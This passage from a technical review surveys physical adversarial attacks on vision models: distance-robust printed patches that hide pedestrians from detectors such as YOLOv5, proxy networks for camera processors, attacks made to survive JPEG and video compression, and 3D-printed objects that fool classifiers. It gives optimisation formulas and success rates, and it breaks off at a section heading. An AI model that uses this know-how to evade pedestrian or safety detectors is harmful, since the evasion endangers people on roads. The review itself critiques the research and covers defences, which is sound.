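The last stage has eight filters, including sharpening, contrast and colour temperature. Sharpening exaggerates the remaining edges but cannot restore detail the sensor lost. The paper counts 15 learned parameters: five for the air, two for the blurs and one for each filter, although two filters have more than one adjustable value.

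To fit these parameters, the team printed 45 images of random colours and photographed them from seven distances between 4 and 40 m, on five days with different skies. They then tested the converter on nine printed crops of adversarial patterns. Its error was about 0.11 at every distance. Plain resizing did equally well at 4 m, but its error rose to about 0.16 at 40 m. Seven small neural networks, each trained for one distance, did no better than resizing, probably because they had far more parameters but were trained on the same few photographs.

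Removing the filters, then the blurs, then the scattering formula raised the average error to 0.12, 0.13 and 0.14 respectively. The last increase is surprisingly large for 40 m of air. Unless the air was very hazy, the scattering formula may also have accounted for other losses of contrast, such as stray light in the lens.

### The conflict between near and far

With the converter, the team found that patterns tended to work either close up or far away, but not both. Only low frequencies remain at long range, and the low-frequency pattern that works there can differ from the one that works close up.

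A variant of the four-pixel model shows the problem. A nearby camera records all four pixels, and its model scores them with the weights (3, −1, 3, −1). A distant camera records only their average, which its model multiplies by −4. The attacker may change each pixel by up to $e$ and needs to raise each score by $2e$. Brightening all four pixels equally raises the nearby score but lowers the distant one. Adding the two gradients gives (2, −2, 2, −2), so an attack that maximises the average score changes the pixels by $(+e, -e, +e, -e)$. This raises the nearby score by $8e$, four times what is needed, and leaves the distant score unchanged.

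The attacker can instead work in two stages. Darkening every pixel by $e/2$ raises the distant score by the required $2e$. Adding an alternating pattern of $\pm e/2$ then gives $(0, -e, 0, -e)$. This second stage raises the nearby score by $2e$ and leaves the average, and hence the distant score, unchanged.

Cheng and colleagues' two-stage optimisation follows the same principle. The first stage uses mostly distant views and produces a patch $P_1$. The second uses mostly near views and starts from $P_1$, with a penalty on changes to its broad shapes:

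$$L = L_{adv} + \sum_b \sigma_b \, \lVert G_b * P_2 - G_b * P_1 \rVert_2$$

Here $L_{adv}$ is the attack's own loss, $P_2$ is the patch being optimised, each $G_b$ is a Gaussian blur of a different width, and the weights $\sigma_b$ are larger for wider blurs. The team also pasted smaller crops of the pattern onto nearby pedestrians, which makes it harder for the near views to alter the overall design. In simulation, the full method had an average success rate of 73%, compared with 66% without the smaller crops. Two runs without either technique, from different random starts, averaged 56% and 43%; one worked better at long range and the other at short range.

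A follow-up on robots supports optimising from far to near. In *Beyond the Patch*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) optimised the surface of an object to attract a robot arm that sees through a wrist camera. Over five stages, they moved the starting distances from about 80 cm to 25 cm. In simulation, the arm went to the adversarial object in 80% of attempts, compared with 74% when they mixed all distances throughout and 67% when they worked from near to far. In the near-to-far order, the later distant views blurred the fine detail that the pattern had already acquired. The far-to-near order also did best in each of the five distance bands tested, though its gain over mixing was smallest at the longest range, where both methods succeeded more than 94% of the time.

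*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* builds the patch from superpixels, groups of neighbouring pixels that share one colour. These coarser areas lose less detail when the image shrinks. In digital tests, the best superpixel patch lowered average precision to 16.28%, compared with 24.97% for the surveillance patch by Thys and colleagues. Grouping the pixels only after optimisation gave 30.64%, so the grouping has to be part of the optimisation. In physical tests with a screen and cardboard figures, the superpixel patches were stronger at most distances from 2 to 9 m, but the results for every patch varied erratically with distance.

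### Physical tests from 3.5 to 41 metres

In the main physical test of the Full Distance Attack, volunteers held printed 72 by 50 cm patches at seven distances. Each result averages three trials. Each trial used a different person and place, with about 30 photographs taken at each distance. The target model was YOLOv5, and the success rate is the share of people it failed to detect.

| Pattern | Average success rate |
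|---|---|
| Random coloured blocks | 5% |
| Neither the converter nor the near-far techniques | 22% |
| Converter only | 65% |
| Converter and near-far techniques | 74% |

The random blocks, a size-matched control, show that covering part of the body explains little of the effect. Most of the improvement came from the converter. The further nine-point gain is less certain, because the two simulated runs without the near-far techniques differed by 13 points only because of their random starts. The study gives no error bars, and the roughly 90 photographs at each distance show only three people in three places.

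The patch was also less effective at close range than the average indicates. In a test at eight other distances, it succeeded 39% of the time at 5 m and 41% at 9 m, but 93% to 98% of the time between 15 and 28 m. The paper reports an average of 76% for this test, which includes photographs from 50 m, where YOLOv5 missed 98% of people even without a patch. Without those photographs, the average is 72%.

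*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) argues that attacks that succeed at long range are unlikely to create serious safety risks, and so considers only close range. In its test, a car approached a pedestrian wearing an A4 patch at about 7 km/h, and the detector missed the pedestrian for more than two seconds over the last 4 m. The argument holds only for slow traffic, because a car at 50 km/h covers 4 m in 0.3 seconds and would have to detect the pedestrian from much further away to stop in time.

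The tests of the separate components used only YOLOv5. The finished patch had success rates of 26% to 63% on six other detectors. A patch optimised against two detectors together reached 75% to 87% on five others. These results show that the attack can transfer between detectors, but they don't show that the converter would help as much on every detector.

The team used only one patch size, so they did not measure how a patch's range depends on its size. Yuan and Zhang varied patch size in their reconstructed scenes and found that larger patches generally succeeded more often, but that patches of every size became weaker outside a favourable range of distances.

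Cheng and colleagues also made full-body clothing, which hid its wearer from YOLOv5 in 76% of front and back views, compared with 37% for an earlier design. The study counts a detection only if the detector's box and the true outline share at least half of their combined area. *AdvSerial* (2026), which attacks pedestrian detectors on fixed cameras, uses the same rule. When Cheng and colleagues removed this requirement, the clothing's success rate fell to 38%, because YOLOv5 often drew small boxes around human-like shapes in the pattern. They point out that the detector had still not found the wearer, but a system that reacts to any detected person would react to those boxes too.

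### Stronger randomisation

An attacker might hope to avoid modelling distance by randomising more strongly. Cheng and colleagues tested this with the T-shirt attack by Xu and colleagues, which resizes the pattern but does not simulate air or camera blur. They increased its random changes of colour and noise:

| Strength of colour and noise randomisation | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Original | 22% |
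| 3 times | 10% |
| 10 times | 8% |

With the randomisation at ten times its original strength, the patch was barely better than random blocks. A possible explanation comes from the linear model in earlier sections, where adding zero-mean noise does not change the average gradient and multiplying every pixel by the same random factor only rescales it. Blur weakens fine detail relative to broad shapes, but neither of these operations does. Strengthening them therefore makes the attacker's task harder without adapting the pattern to distance. A neural network is not linear, so noise can affect the pattern's coarseness, but it gave no benefit here.

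Athalye and colleagues' argument for a crude proxy holds only if the proxy covers the real conditions, and these wider ranges still did not include the blur that a distant pattern undergoes. Because the test did not include random blur of roughly the right strength, it shows that the kind of transformation matters, but not that an attacker needs a converter fitted to photographs. The finished patch also worked on two other makes of phone, with success rates of 68% and 72%, so an exact match to one camera may not be necessary. Blur would still have to be combined with geometric changes, as Yuan and Zhang's tests showed.

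Evidence on random weather is less clear. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* added simulated rain, snow, fog and large brightness changes to the optimisation. In digital tests without weather, a patch trained this way and placed on the vehicle's roof reduced the detector's confidence by 54% on average, compared with 73% for a patch trained without weather. The paper concludes that weather made the optimisation harder without improving the patches. But the weather-trained patch lowered mean average precision further, to 4.10% compared with 5.98%. Both patterns held for all three patch arrangements, with and without weather in the test images, so the value of training with weather depends on whether the attacker wants to lower the detector's confidence or its precision and recall.

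## Camera processing, noise and compression

Cheng and colleagues used eight simple filters to imitate everything a camera does after its sensor. A real camera measures the light with some noise, then processes the measurements in steps that differ between manufacturers. Few researchers have studied this part of the imaging chain. Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, reviewed 42 security papers on cameras for autonomous vehicles. Only five concerned the image signal processor, and three of those were about image scaling.

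### Sensor noise

Each cell of a sensor converts light into electrons and counts them. Zhang, Dong and Heide (2021), in *All You Need is RAW*, describe the reading of one cell with a formula that, for a single colour, comes to

$$I = b + n_q + \kappa \min(e_s, \; e + n_I + n_d)$$

Here $e$ is the number of electrons released by light from the scene, $n_I$ is the number released by heat, and $n_d$ is electronic noise that does not depend on the light. The cell can hold at most $e_s$ electrons. The constant $\kappa$ is the gain, $b$ is the reading in complete darkness, and $n_q$ is the error from converting the result to a digital value.

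Light arrives in random amounts, so $e$ follows a Poisson distribution: if a cell collects $N$ electrons on average, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{N}$. This is shot noise, and it grows with brightness. Read noise comes from the electronics and is Gaussian. As *ISPCloak* (2026) notes, it does not depend on the signal. With a read noise of $\sigma_r$ electrons, the two together have a standard deviation of

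$$\sqrt{N + \sigma_r^2}$$

Suppose a cell holds 10,000 electrons and the read noise is 5. For the last row of the table, also suppose a typical tone curve, which raises values between 0 and 1 to the power 1/2.2.

| | Dark area | Bright area |
|---|---|---|
| Average electrons | 100 | 9,000 |
| Noise, electrons | 11.2 | 95.0 |
| Noise as a share of the signal | 11.2% | 1.1% |
| Noise in the finished picture, grey levels | 1.6 | 1.2 |

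EOT usually adds Gaussian noise of the same strength to every pixel. In Athalye and colleagues' test on flat images, the noise had a standard deviation of up to about 25 grey levels, far more than a camera produces in good light. The simulated noise is also independent from pixel to pixel, whereas a camera's processing blends neighbouring pixels, which turns the noise into soft blotches.

EOT requires randomness that does not depend on what the attacker adjusts, but Poisson noise depends on the pattern's brightness. For all but the darkest areas, an attacker can replace the Poisson count with $N + \sqrt{N}\,z$, where $N$ is the expected count and $z$ is a standard normal draw. The randomness is then in $z$ alone, and the expression has an ordinary derivative with respect to $N$.

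### The stages of processing

A sensor cell cannot distinguish colours, so manufacturers cover each cell with a coloured filter. The most common arrangement, the Bayer pattern, repeats a square of one red, one blue and two green filters. The processor turns the cells' readings into a picture in roughly the following order.

| Stage | What it does | Gradient | Effect on an adversarial pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
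| Demosaicing | Estimates the two colours that each cell did not record | Available for simple interpolation | Removes or recolours very fine detail |
| Denoising | Averages similar neighbouring pixels | Available for smooth filters | Weakens faint, fine patterns and mostly spares strong edges |
| White balance | Multiplies each colour channel by a factor | Available, except where values reach the maximum | Shifts all the colours together |
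| Colour and tone correction | Mixes the channels, then applies a brightness curve | Available, except where values reach a limit | Raises contrast in some tones and lowers it in others |
| Sharpening | Exaggerates differences between neighbours | Available | Strengthens the edges that remain |
| Compression | Rounds the strength of each spatial frequency | Zero almost everywhere | Removes faint, fine detail |

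Demosaicing can erase a pattern completely. Suppose red stripes one sensor cell wide alternate with black ones. Red filters cover only every second column, so the red cells record either all of the red stripes or none of them, and the picture shows a uniform area. White balance can remove gradients by pushing values to their maximum. If the camera doubles a red reading of 0.6, the result stops at 1, and a slightly redder print would make no difference. The camera usually estimates its white balance factors from the scene, so a large coloured patch can also change how its own colours appear in the picture.

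Most of these stages have usable derivatives in principle, but an attacker cannot compute a gradient because manufacturers keep their processors secret. The attacker can still run an image through a processor and record the result.

### Proxy networks

A proxy network is a neural network trained to imitate such a processor. Phan, Mannan and Heide (2021), in *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*, used proxies to attack two commercial processors:

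1. They ran raw images, the sensor's unprocessed readings, through the real processor and recorded its output.
2. They trained a network to reproduce that output.
3. They used the network to compute perturbations for the images they wanted to attack, and ran the perturbed images through the real processor.
4. They trained the network further on these new pairs, which gave a "local" proxy.
5. They computed the final perturbations with the local proxy and tested them on the real processor.

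The first proxy's output looked right, but attacks based on it often failed. A close imitation can still have the wrong gradient. For example, $x + 0.01\sin(100x)$ never differs from $x$ by more than 0.01, yet its slope varies between 0 and 2, while the slope of $x$ is always 1. The extra training in the fourth step makes the proxy accurate for the small changes that the attack uses.

### Perturbations for one camera only

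Phan and colleagues wanted to fool a classifier behind one processor without affecting the same classifier behind others. With $f$ for the pipeline under attack, $f_i$ for the others, $\mathcal{L}$ for the cross-entropy loss and $y_{adv}$ for the chosen class, they minimised

$$\mathcal{L}(f(x+\delta), y_{adv}) + \sum_i \mathcal{L}(f_i(x+\delta), f_i(x))$$

The first term pushes one pipeline towards the chosen class, and the sum keeps the others at their original predictions. The test used 1,000 ImageNet images, the two commercial processors and two simple software ones. Transfer is the share of perturbed images that another pipeline misclassified.

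| Pipeline under attack | Success, ordinary attack | Transfer to the others | Success, camera-specific attack | Transfer to the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movidius Myriad 2 | 93.5% | 28.4% to 39.7% | 92.2% | 0% to 4.3% |
| ARM Mali C71 | 94.4% | 14.5% to 34.3% | 93.8% | 0% to 4.8% |
| Demosaicing and a smoothing filter | 97.3% | 18.9% to 94.3% | 97.3% | 0% to 4.7% |
| Demosaicing only | 98.2% | 23.3% to 40.4% | 98.2% | 0% to 4.8% |

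Even the ordinary attacks, which were not designed to be camera-specific, usually failed with a different image processor. Making the perturbations camera-specific barely reduced their success rate.

The team photographed images on a monitor rather than physical objects, and added the perturbations to the raw files afterwards, so a real attacker would need access to the camera's internal data. In a second experiment, they displayed altered images on the monitor, designed to work with one lens but not another. About 90% of those attacks succeeded and fewer than 10% transferred to the other lens, but the camera stood on a tripod directly in front of the screen.

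### A patch for six cameras

A printed patch often has the opposite requirement, because the attacker may not know which camera will photograph it. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection*, trained a proxy network with six adjustable settings for colour, tone and denoising. The training data were 2,270 examples from an open-source simulator of a camera's processor. With $P$ for the patch, $\Theta$ for the settings, $h$ for the proxy, $g$ for the detector, $L$ for its error and $A$ for pasting the patch into an image, their method amounts to

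$$\max_{P} \; \min_{\Theta} \; L\big(g(A(x, h(P; \Theta))), \, y\big)$$

The optimisation is a form of worst-case search that alternates between 20 steps to improve the patch and 20 to look for camera settings under which it fails. Only the patch passes through the proxy, but a real processor handles the whole frame, so the simulation omits any effect of the scene on the patch's colours.

A participant carried each of six printed patches in front of two cameras and four phones. The researchers took five photographs of each patch with each device in each of four sessions, or 720 in all. The table shows how often the target model, YOLOv5, missed the person.

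| Patch | Sony | Canon | iPhone | Redmi | Huawei | Samsung | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Thys and colleagues | 20% | 35% | 0% | 10% | 20% | 20% | 17.5% |
| New method, no camera model | 55% | 70% | 60% | 75% | 85% | 75% | 70.0% |
| New method, random camera settings | 75% | 65% | 70% | 70% | 80% | 50% | 68.3% |
| New method, full | 95% | 95% | 100% | 90% | 100% | 95% | 95.8% |

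The sixth patch, from an attack called T-SEA, succeeded once in 120 photographs.

The new method reached 70% without a camera model, which accounts for most of its improvement over the older patch. Adding the proxy with random settings, as EOT would, made no difference. The remaining gain of about 26 percentage points appeared only when the optimisation searched for the most harmful settings.

Each percentage for a single camera rests on 20 photographs, so one photograph changes it by five points. A measured rate of 95% is compatible with a true rate from about 75% to nearly 100%, so the differences between cameras in the last row are weak evidence that the cameras really differ. The overall difference between 115 and 84 successes out of 120 is much harder to attribute to chance. However, five photographs from one session resemble each other, so they provide less evidence than five independent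 ones.

### How JPEG compresses an image

Most cameras and websites then compress the picture, often as a JPEG. Shin and Song (2017), in *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images*, set out the steps that matter for an attack:

1. **Colour.** The encoder converts red, green and blue into one brightness channel and two colour channels.
2. **Subsampling.** It halves the width and height of the colour channels by averaging squares of four pixels.
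3. **Blocks.** It divides each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels.
4. **Cosine transform.** It rewrites each block as a sum of 64 fixed wave patterns, from a uniform tone to a fine chequered one. A coefficient $C_{i,j}$ gives the strength of each pattern.
5. **Quantisation.** It divides each coefficient by a step size $Q_{i,j}$ and rounds the result to a whole number:

$$D_{i,j} = \mathrm{round}\left(\frac{C_{i,j}}{Q_{i,j}}\right)$$

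The decoder multiplies the stored values by the step sizes and reverses the other operations. The step sizes are larger for fine detail, and a lower quality setting enlarges all of them. At quality 50, the brightness channel's step size is 16 for the uniform pattern and 99 for the finest one.

In a block of plain mid-grey, a checkerboard that raises and lowers alternate pixels by 4 grey levels has its largest coefficient, about 26, in the finest pattern. Dividing this by 99 gives 0.27, which rounds to zero. The other coefficients also round to zero after division, so the checkerboard disappears. Raising every pixel by 4 levels instead gives a coefficient of 32 in the uniform pattern. Dividing this by 16 gives exactly 2, so the change survives intact.

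### Gradients through rounding

A small change to 0.27 still rounds to zero, so the derivative of rounding is zero everywhere except at the jumps between whole numbers, where it does not exist. An attacker who computes a gradient through ordinary JPEG gets zero for every pixel. Shin and Song replaced rounding with

$$\mathrm{round}(x) + \big(x - \mathrm{round}(x)\big)^3$$

This differs from true rounding by at most 0.125, and its slope is $3(x - \mathrm{round}(x))^2$. A coefficient at 0.05 steps would need a large change to survive rounding, and the slope there is only 0.0075. At 0.45 steps, a small change is enough to make the coefficient round to the next whole number, and the slope is 0.61.

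*Generating Robust Adversarial Examples against Online Social Networks (OSNs)* (2023) compares the cubic approximation to rounding with a Fourier series, and *JPEG Inspired Deep Learning* (2024) describes an approach that instead adds uniform noise as wide as a quantisation step. A straight-through estimator rounds normally but computes gradients as if there were no rounding.

Besides rounding, JPEG limits pixel values and step sizes. Reich, Debnath and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable JPEG*, found that earlier differentiable versions omitted some of these limits. Including them cut the average squared error relative to real JPEG to less than half that of the best recent alternative, and to about a ninth at strong compression.

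### Perturbations that survive JPEG

Several early papers proposed JPEG compression as a defence. Shin and Song tested it with targeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, with a budget of 7 grey levels. They computed gradients for the plain classifier, the classifier with JPEG compression at quality 25 applied to its input, or four versions together (no compression and qualities 75, 50 and 25).

| Gradients from | No compression | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 25 |
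|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier | 99.2% | 9.6% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Quality 25 only | 1.3% | 3.3% | 14.2% | 64.5% |
| All four versions | 97.2% | 90.5% | 84.2% | 69.1% |

An attack designed for one compression quality setting failed at the others, much as Phan and colleagues' perturbations failed with other image processors. Designing the attack for several settings at once solved the problem and increased the total size of the perturbation by only about 13%, within the same per-pixel limit. The combined attack gave more weight to the versions on which it was least successful, which places it between an attack optimized for the average case and one optimized for the worst case.

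In *Towards JPEG-Compression Invariance for Adversarial Optimization* (2025), Soares de Souza, Meißner and Geierhos search for a suitable JPEG quality setting. They report a better balance between attack success and the visibility of the perturbation than earlier JPEG-resistant attacks achieved.

In *MetaCloak-JPEG*, Fardin, Alam and colleagues (2026) added JPEG compression to EOT's transformation distribution. Their perturbations are meant to protect people's photographs from use in deepfakes. About 85% of the sampled transformations include compression. The lowest JPEG quality allowed falls from 95 to 50 during the first half of the optimisation, because strong compression at the start made the gradients too noisy. At quality 50, only 56.5% of the energy at high frequencies survived, against at least 95% at low frequencies. Shin and Song had routed an attack's gradients through JPEG nine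 years earlier, although the paper describes itself as the first to do so. It reports that 91.3% of the protective effect survives compression, but the test used only four images and did not measure whether anyone could still make a deepfake from them.

JPEG compression affects printed patches less, because their broad, high-contrast shapes have coefficients many times larger than the quantisation steps. When Wei and colleagues compressed their photographs, the full method's success rate fell only slightly, from 95.8% to 93.3%. The rates for the versions with no camera model and with random settings rose to 90.8% and 89.2%. Wei and colleagues do not explain the rise, which removed most of the full method's advantage. The benefit of searching over camera settings may therefore depend on how the picture is processed afterwards.

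### Video codecs

A video codec such as H.264 predicts much of each frame from other frames and compresses the remaining difference. It makes many discrete choices in the process, and according to *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking* (2026), no compact differentiable formula reproduces them.

Research on watermarks, hidden patterns that must also survive compression, offers one way around this, and research on compression itself offers another. *COVER* (2026), a watermarking paper, chains together simple differentiable operations such as blur and resampling at random strengths, much as EOT does, and then tests the result on real codecs. *Differentiable Proxy Learning for Adaptive Quantization Control in H.264 Video Coding* (2026) trains a proxy network to imitate H.264, but only its method of coding a frame without reference to others.

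An attack may not need an accurate model of the codec to survive compression. In *Adversarial Deepfakes* (2020), perturbations optimised over random transformations still fooled two deepfake detectors 80.39% and 90.50% of the time after very strong H.264 compression. Resizing can weaken an attack more than compression does. *Poisoning Prompt-Guided Sampling in Video Large Language Models* (2025) reports that H.264 lowered a digital attack's success by 11 percentage points, while reducing the video to 360 lines lowered it by 48 points.

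*CivicBench* (2026) combines resizing and compression in tests of detectors for AI-generated political video. After resizing to 360 lines and H.264 compression, 45% of the perturbations that had hidden a generated clip still worked. An attack that included these steps still hid none of 34 generated clips from one detector. Under such an attack, another detector flagged 16% of real clips as generated, compared with 13% after resizing and compression alone. The detectors had been trained to resist perturbations, which also affected these results. All of the video studies altered digital files, so they provide little evidence about printed patterns.

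Compression can also help an attacker who perturbs an image after a system has compressed it. *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (2026) studies this case. An attacker using a printed object cannot exploit this, because the camera photographs the object before the system compresses the image.

### Camera processing as a defence

A defender can process a picture further to remove more of its fine detail. Zhang and colleagues convert a suspect picture back into an estimate of the sensor's raw readings, then process those readings again with a neural network and a conventional processor. The network supplies 70% of the final picture, and the conventional processor, which has no usable gradient, supplies 30%.

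A classifier with this defence labelled 66.17% of ImageNet images correctly under a standard iterative attack with a budget of 4 grey levels, compared with 21.74% for one defended by JPEG. The attacker computed these perturbations for the undefended classifier. When the attack also used an approximate gradient for the defence, accuracy fell to 38.85%, and to 0.08% with JPEG. The processing therefore still helped against an attacker who knew about it, but the 38.85% figure depends on how accurate the approximation was. Phan and colleagues needed a specially trained local proxy before their own attacks on real processors succeeded consistently, and a similar proxy might lower the figure further.

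Wei and colleagues took this defence as evidence that a camera's processing naturally weakens attacks. But when they applied four simulated camera settings to nine patches in digital tests, the attack success rate rose in 35 of the 36 cases. It rose even for random noise, so part of the increase probably came from the processing making people harder to detect.

Adversarial training protected their detector much better. After training on images with these patches, the detector missed the person in at most 10.8% of the physical photographs. But its average precision was 92% to 96% on digital images with patches and only about 84% on clean ones, which suggests that it had learned to treat a patch as a sign that a person was present. The test does not show whether the detector would resist a patch of a different design.

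## Three-dimensional printed objects

A camera in front of a flat print captures the whole pattern, but when a solid object turns, part of its surface is hidden. Athalye and colleagues extended EOT to solid objects by treating the rendering of a three-dimensional scene as another random transformation. They represented the object as a mesh, a surface made of triangles, and changed only its texture, the image wrapped around the mesh.

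### Hidden surfaces and perspective

Even a simple ball never shows half of its surface. If its radius is $r$ and the camera is at a distance $d$ from its centre, the visible share is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{r}{d}\right)$$

which is one third when $d = 3r$. Less regular objects also block the view of their own parts, an effect called self-occlusion. A turtle's head, for example, hides some of its shell from the front.

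Perspective is also more complicated for a solid object than for a flat poster. A single 3-by-3 matrix maps every point on a poster to its position in the image. The parts of a solid object's surface face different directions, so one part can appear at full width while the part next to it looks very narrow.

A pattern in one place stops working when that place turns away from the camera, so the texture needs adversarial detail on every side of the object. Views from opposite sides of a ball share no texels, so the colours chosen for one do not constrain the other, but the views in between share texels with both.

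### Rendering as a matrix

EOT needs a gradient that runs from the pixels of the picture back to the texels. For a fixed pose, camera and light, a simple renderer traces each pixel to a spot on the surface and mixes the texels it finds there. The mixing weights depend on the geometry and the light but not on the texels' colours. With $x_j$ for the value of texel $j$, pixel $i$ is

$$I_i = \sum_j M_{ij}\, x_j + b_i$$

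where $b_i$ is whatever the background contributes. The whole picture is then $Mx + b$. By the chain rule, a texel's gradient adds up the gradients of all the pixels it appears in, each multiplied by its weight:

$$\nabla_x L = M^{\top} \nabla_I L$$

Standard renderers compute which point of the texture each pixel shows. Athalye and colleagues modified one to output these coordinates, built $M$ and $b$ from them, and differentiated $Mx + b$ instead of the renderer. They had to recompute $M$ and $b$ for every new pose.

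Suppose a texture has two texels with brightness 0.2 and 0.6, and the picture has three pixels. The first pixel shows only the first texel, and the middle one shows half of each. The last shows half of the second texel and half of a background with brightness 0.8. Then

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \quad b = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0 \\ 0.4 \end{pmatrix}, \quad Mx + b = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 \\ 0.4 \\ 0.7 \end{pmatrix}$$

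If the gradient of the attacker's objective with respect to the three pixels is (2, −1, 3), the gradient with respect to the texels is

$$M^{\top} \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ -1 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 - 0.5 \\ -0.5 + 1.5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 \\ 1.0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Raising both texels by 0.1 therefore raises the objective by 0.25. If an attacker could change each pixel separately by 0.1, darkening the middle pixel and lightening the other two would raise the objective by 0.6. This is impossible on the object because the middle pixel has no texel of its own.

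Now suppose the object turns so that the second texel fills the first two pixels and the first texel is hidden. If the pixel gradient in this pose is (−3, 1, 2), the texel gradient is (0, −2). The average over the two poses is (0.75, −0.5), so EOT darkens the second texel, although optimizing for the first pose alone would lighten it.

The formula is exact only for simple rendering. It fails where a pixel reaches its maximum brightness, or where light bounces from one part of the object to another, because the two parts' colours multiply. Changing the object's shape changes $M$, so computing gradients with respect to shape requires a more complex renderer.

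### Two hundred simulated textures

Athalye and colleagues tested the method on ten 3D models: a barrel, a baseball, a dog, an orange, a turtle, a clownfish, a sofa, a teddy bear, a car and a taxi. They chose 20 random target classes for each model, which gave 200 textures. Each optimisation step averaged the loss over 40 poses. Rendering was slow, so they reused up to 80% of the poses from one step to the next.

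They then rendered each finished texture in 100 random poses. The object could have any rotation, and the background was a plain random colour.

| Texture | Views given the true class | Views given the chosen class |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.8% | 0.01% |
| Adversarial | 1.1% | 83.4% |

The classifier misidentified nearly a third of the views even with the original textures, so an error rate would have exaggerated the attack's effect.

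The long tail of weak textures gave a standard deviation of 21.7 percentage points, compared with 4.4 in the test on flat images. A set in which 85% of the textures worked in 93% of views, and the rest in 30%, would have roughly the same mean and standard deviation. The solid objects also needed much larger changes, with an average colour distance per pixel about 100 times that of the flat images.

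### The turtle and the baseball

For the physical test, the team 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball in full colour. They randomly chose "rifle" as the target class for the turtle and "espresso" for the baseball. They added random lighting, colour errors and camera noise to the random poses, with colour values on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Added effect | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness, amount added | −0.15 | 0.15 |
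| Brightness, multiplier | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Each colour channel, amount added | −0.15 | 0.15 |
| Each colour channel, multiplier | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation | 0 | 0.1 |

Together, these ranges can turn a mid-tone into almost anything from black to full brightness. A texture that survives them cannot depend on exact colours and must rely mostly on contrasts between areas.

The team took 100 photographs of each object from many sides. The classifier had recognised the unaltered prints every time.

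| Object | Chosen class | Another wrong class | True class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | 59% | 31% | 10% |

Many of the other wrong answers were close to the target. After "rifle", the most common labels for the turtle were "revolver", "holster" and "assault rifle", and the classifier often called the baseball "coffee" or "bakery". An attacker who only wanted the turtle classified as some kind of weapon would therefore have succeeded more than 82% of the time.

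Two printed objects are enough to prove that physical adversarial objects exist and that a change of viewpoint does not always protect a classifier. They provide little evidence of how often the method works. If it worked on only a quarter of all objects, it would still succeed on both of two randomly chosen objects about 6% of the time. The experiment also does not show how much of the effect was lost in printing, because Athalye and colleagues report no simulated success rates for these two textures.

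The objects were tested only on Inception v3, a 2015 network whose gradients the attack used, so the results do not show whether the objects would fool another model. The optimisation also covered a narrow range of camera distances, with the farthest only 1.2 times the nearest.

### Colour errors in 3D printing

Athalye and colleagues found large colour errors even in the best commercial 3D printing they could buy. The printed object differed visibly from both its digital texture and a copy of the texture from an ordinary laser printer. They used the random channel errors in the table to account for these differences.

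Later measurements show why a colour chart would be difficult to use on a solid object. For *Preliminary colour characterisation of a Stratasys J750 digital anatomy printer*, Badar, Vandi and colleagues (2023) printed 33 small blocks in 23 colours and measured five faces of each. They used a version of the CIEDE2000 colour difference adjusted for solid objects. The difference between the chosen colour and the average of the five faces ranged from 2.1 for black to 9.5 for the worst colour.

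The errors depended on the colour in the file, the material inside the block and the face being measured. The printer's pure cyan, magenta and yellow resins are translucent, so the material inside a block affects how its surface looks. When the researchers replaced the default filling with white resin, accuracy improved for all ten colours they reprinted, by 0.2 for white and 4.9 for pure yellow. The top face was also more accurate on average than the other four, which did not differ significantly from one another.

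In a review of full-colour 3D printing, Yuan, Chen and Li (2021) note that printers place colour less precisely on rough surfaces than on smooth ones, and that complex curved surfaces and glossy or transparent materials are hard to measure with existing instruments.

A single random error per colour channel shifts the whole object in the same way, so it does not represent differences between faces or between thick and thin parts. The turtle and baseball worked despite this simplification, perhaps because the ranges were wide.

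### Changing the shape

An attacker can also change the object's shape and leave its colours alone. This avoids colour errors and requires only a single-material printer. But shape affects a camera image only indirectly, through outlines and shading, so a slight change of shape gives the attacker less control over the image than a change of colour.

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *MeshAdv*, tested shape changes on models of aeroplanes, bicycles and other objects with plain, uniform surfaces. They moved the corners of the mesh, called vertices, which tilts the surrounding triangles and changes how much light they reflect. To keep the surface smooth, they penalised differences between the movements of neighbouring vertices:

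$$\sum_{i} \sum_{q \in N(i)} \lVert \Delta v_i - \Delta v_q \rVert_2^2$$

Here $\Delta v_i$ is the movement of vertex $i$, and $N(i)$ is the set of vertices connected to it. The largest movements occurred at sharply curved places near the camera, such as edges.

Almost every targeted attack succeeded from a single known viewpoint. In 99.3% of 3,820 trials, people who saw a picture of an altered object for two seconds still chose its true class over the target class. The attack was weaker when the camera could move. The table shows how often targeted attacks succeeded on 20 new views after optimisation on 5, 10 or 15 fixed views from the same range of horizontal angles.

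| Range of angles | 5 views | 10 views | 15 views |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 67% | 73% | 79% |
| 35° | 45% | 58% | 74% |
| 60° | 28% | 38% | 48% |

Adding more views helped throughout, so some of the failures came from overfitting to too few views. Athalye and colleagues made textures that did better over all rotations, but they drew new poses at every step and made more visible changes, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of shape.

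Xiao and colleagues did not print their altered objects. When they rendered the objects with a more realistic renderer, untargeted attacks still worked about 60% of the time, but targeted attacks barely worked. An attack that acts through shading depends on how accurately the renderer models light, so its success rate could fall as much in front of a real camera.

### Near-isometric deformations

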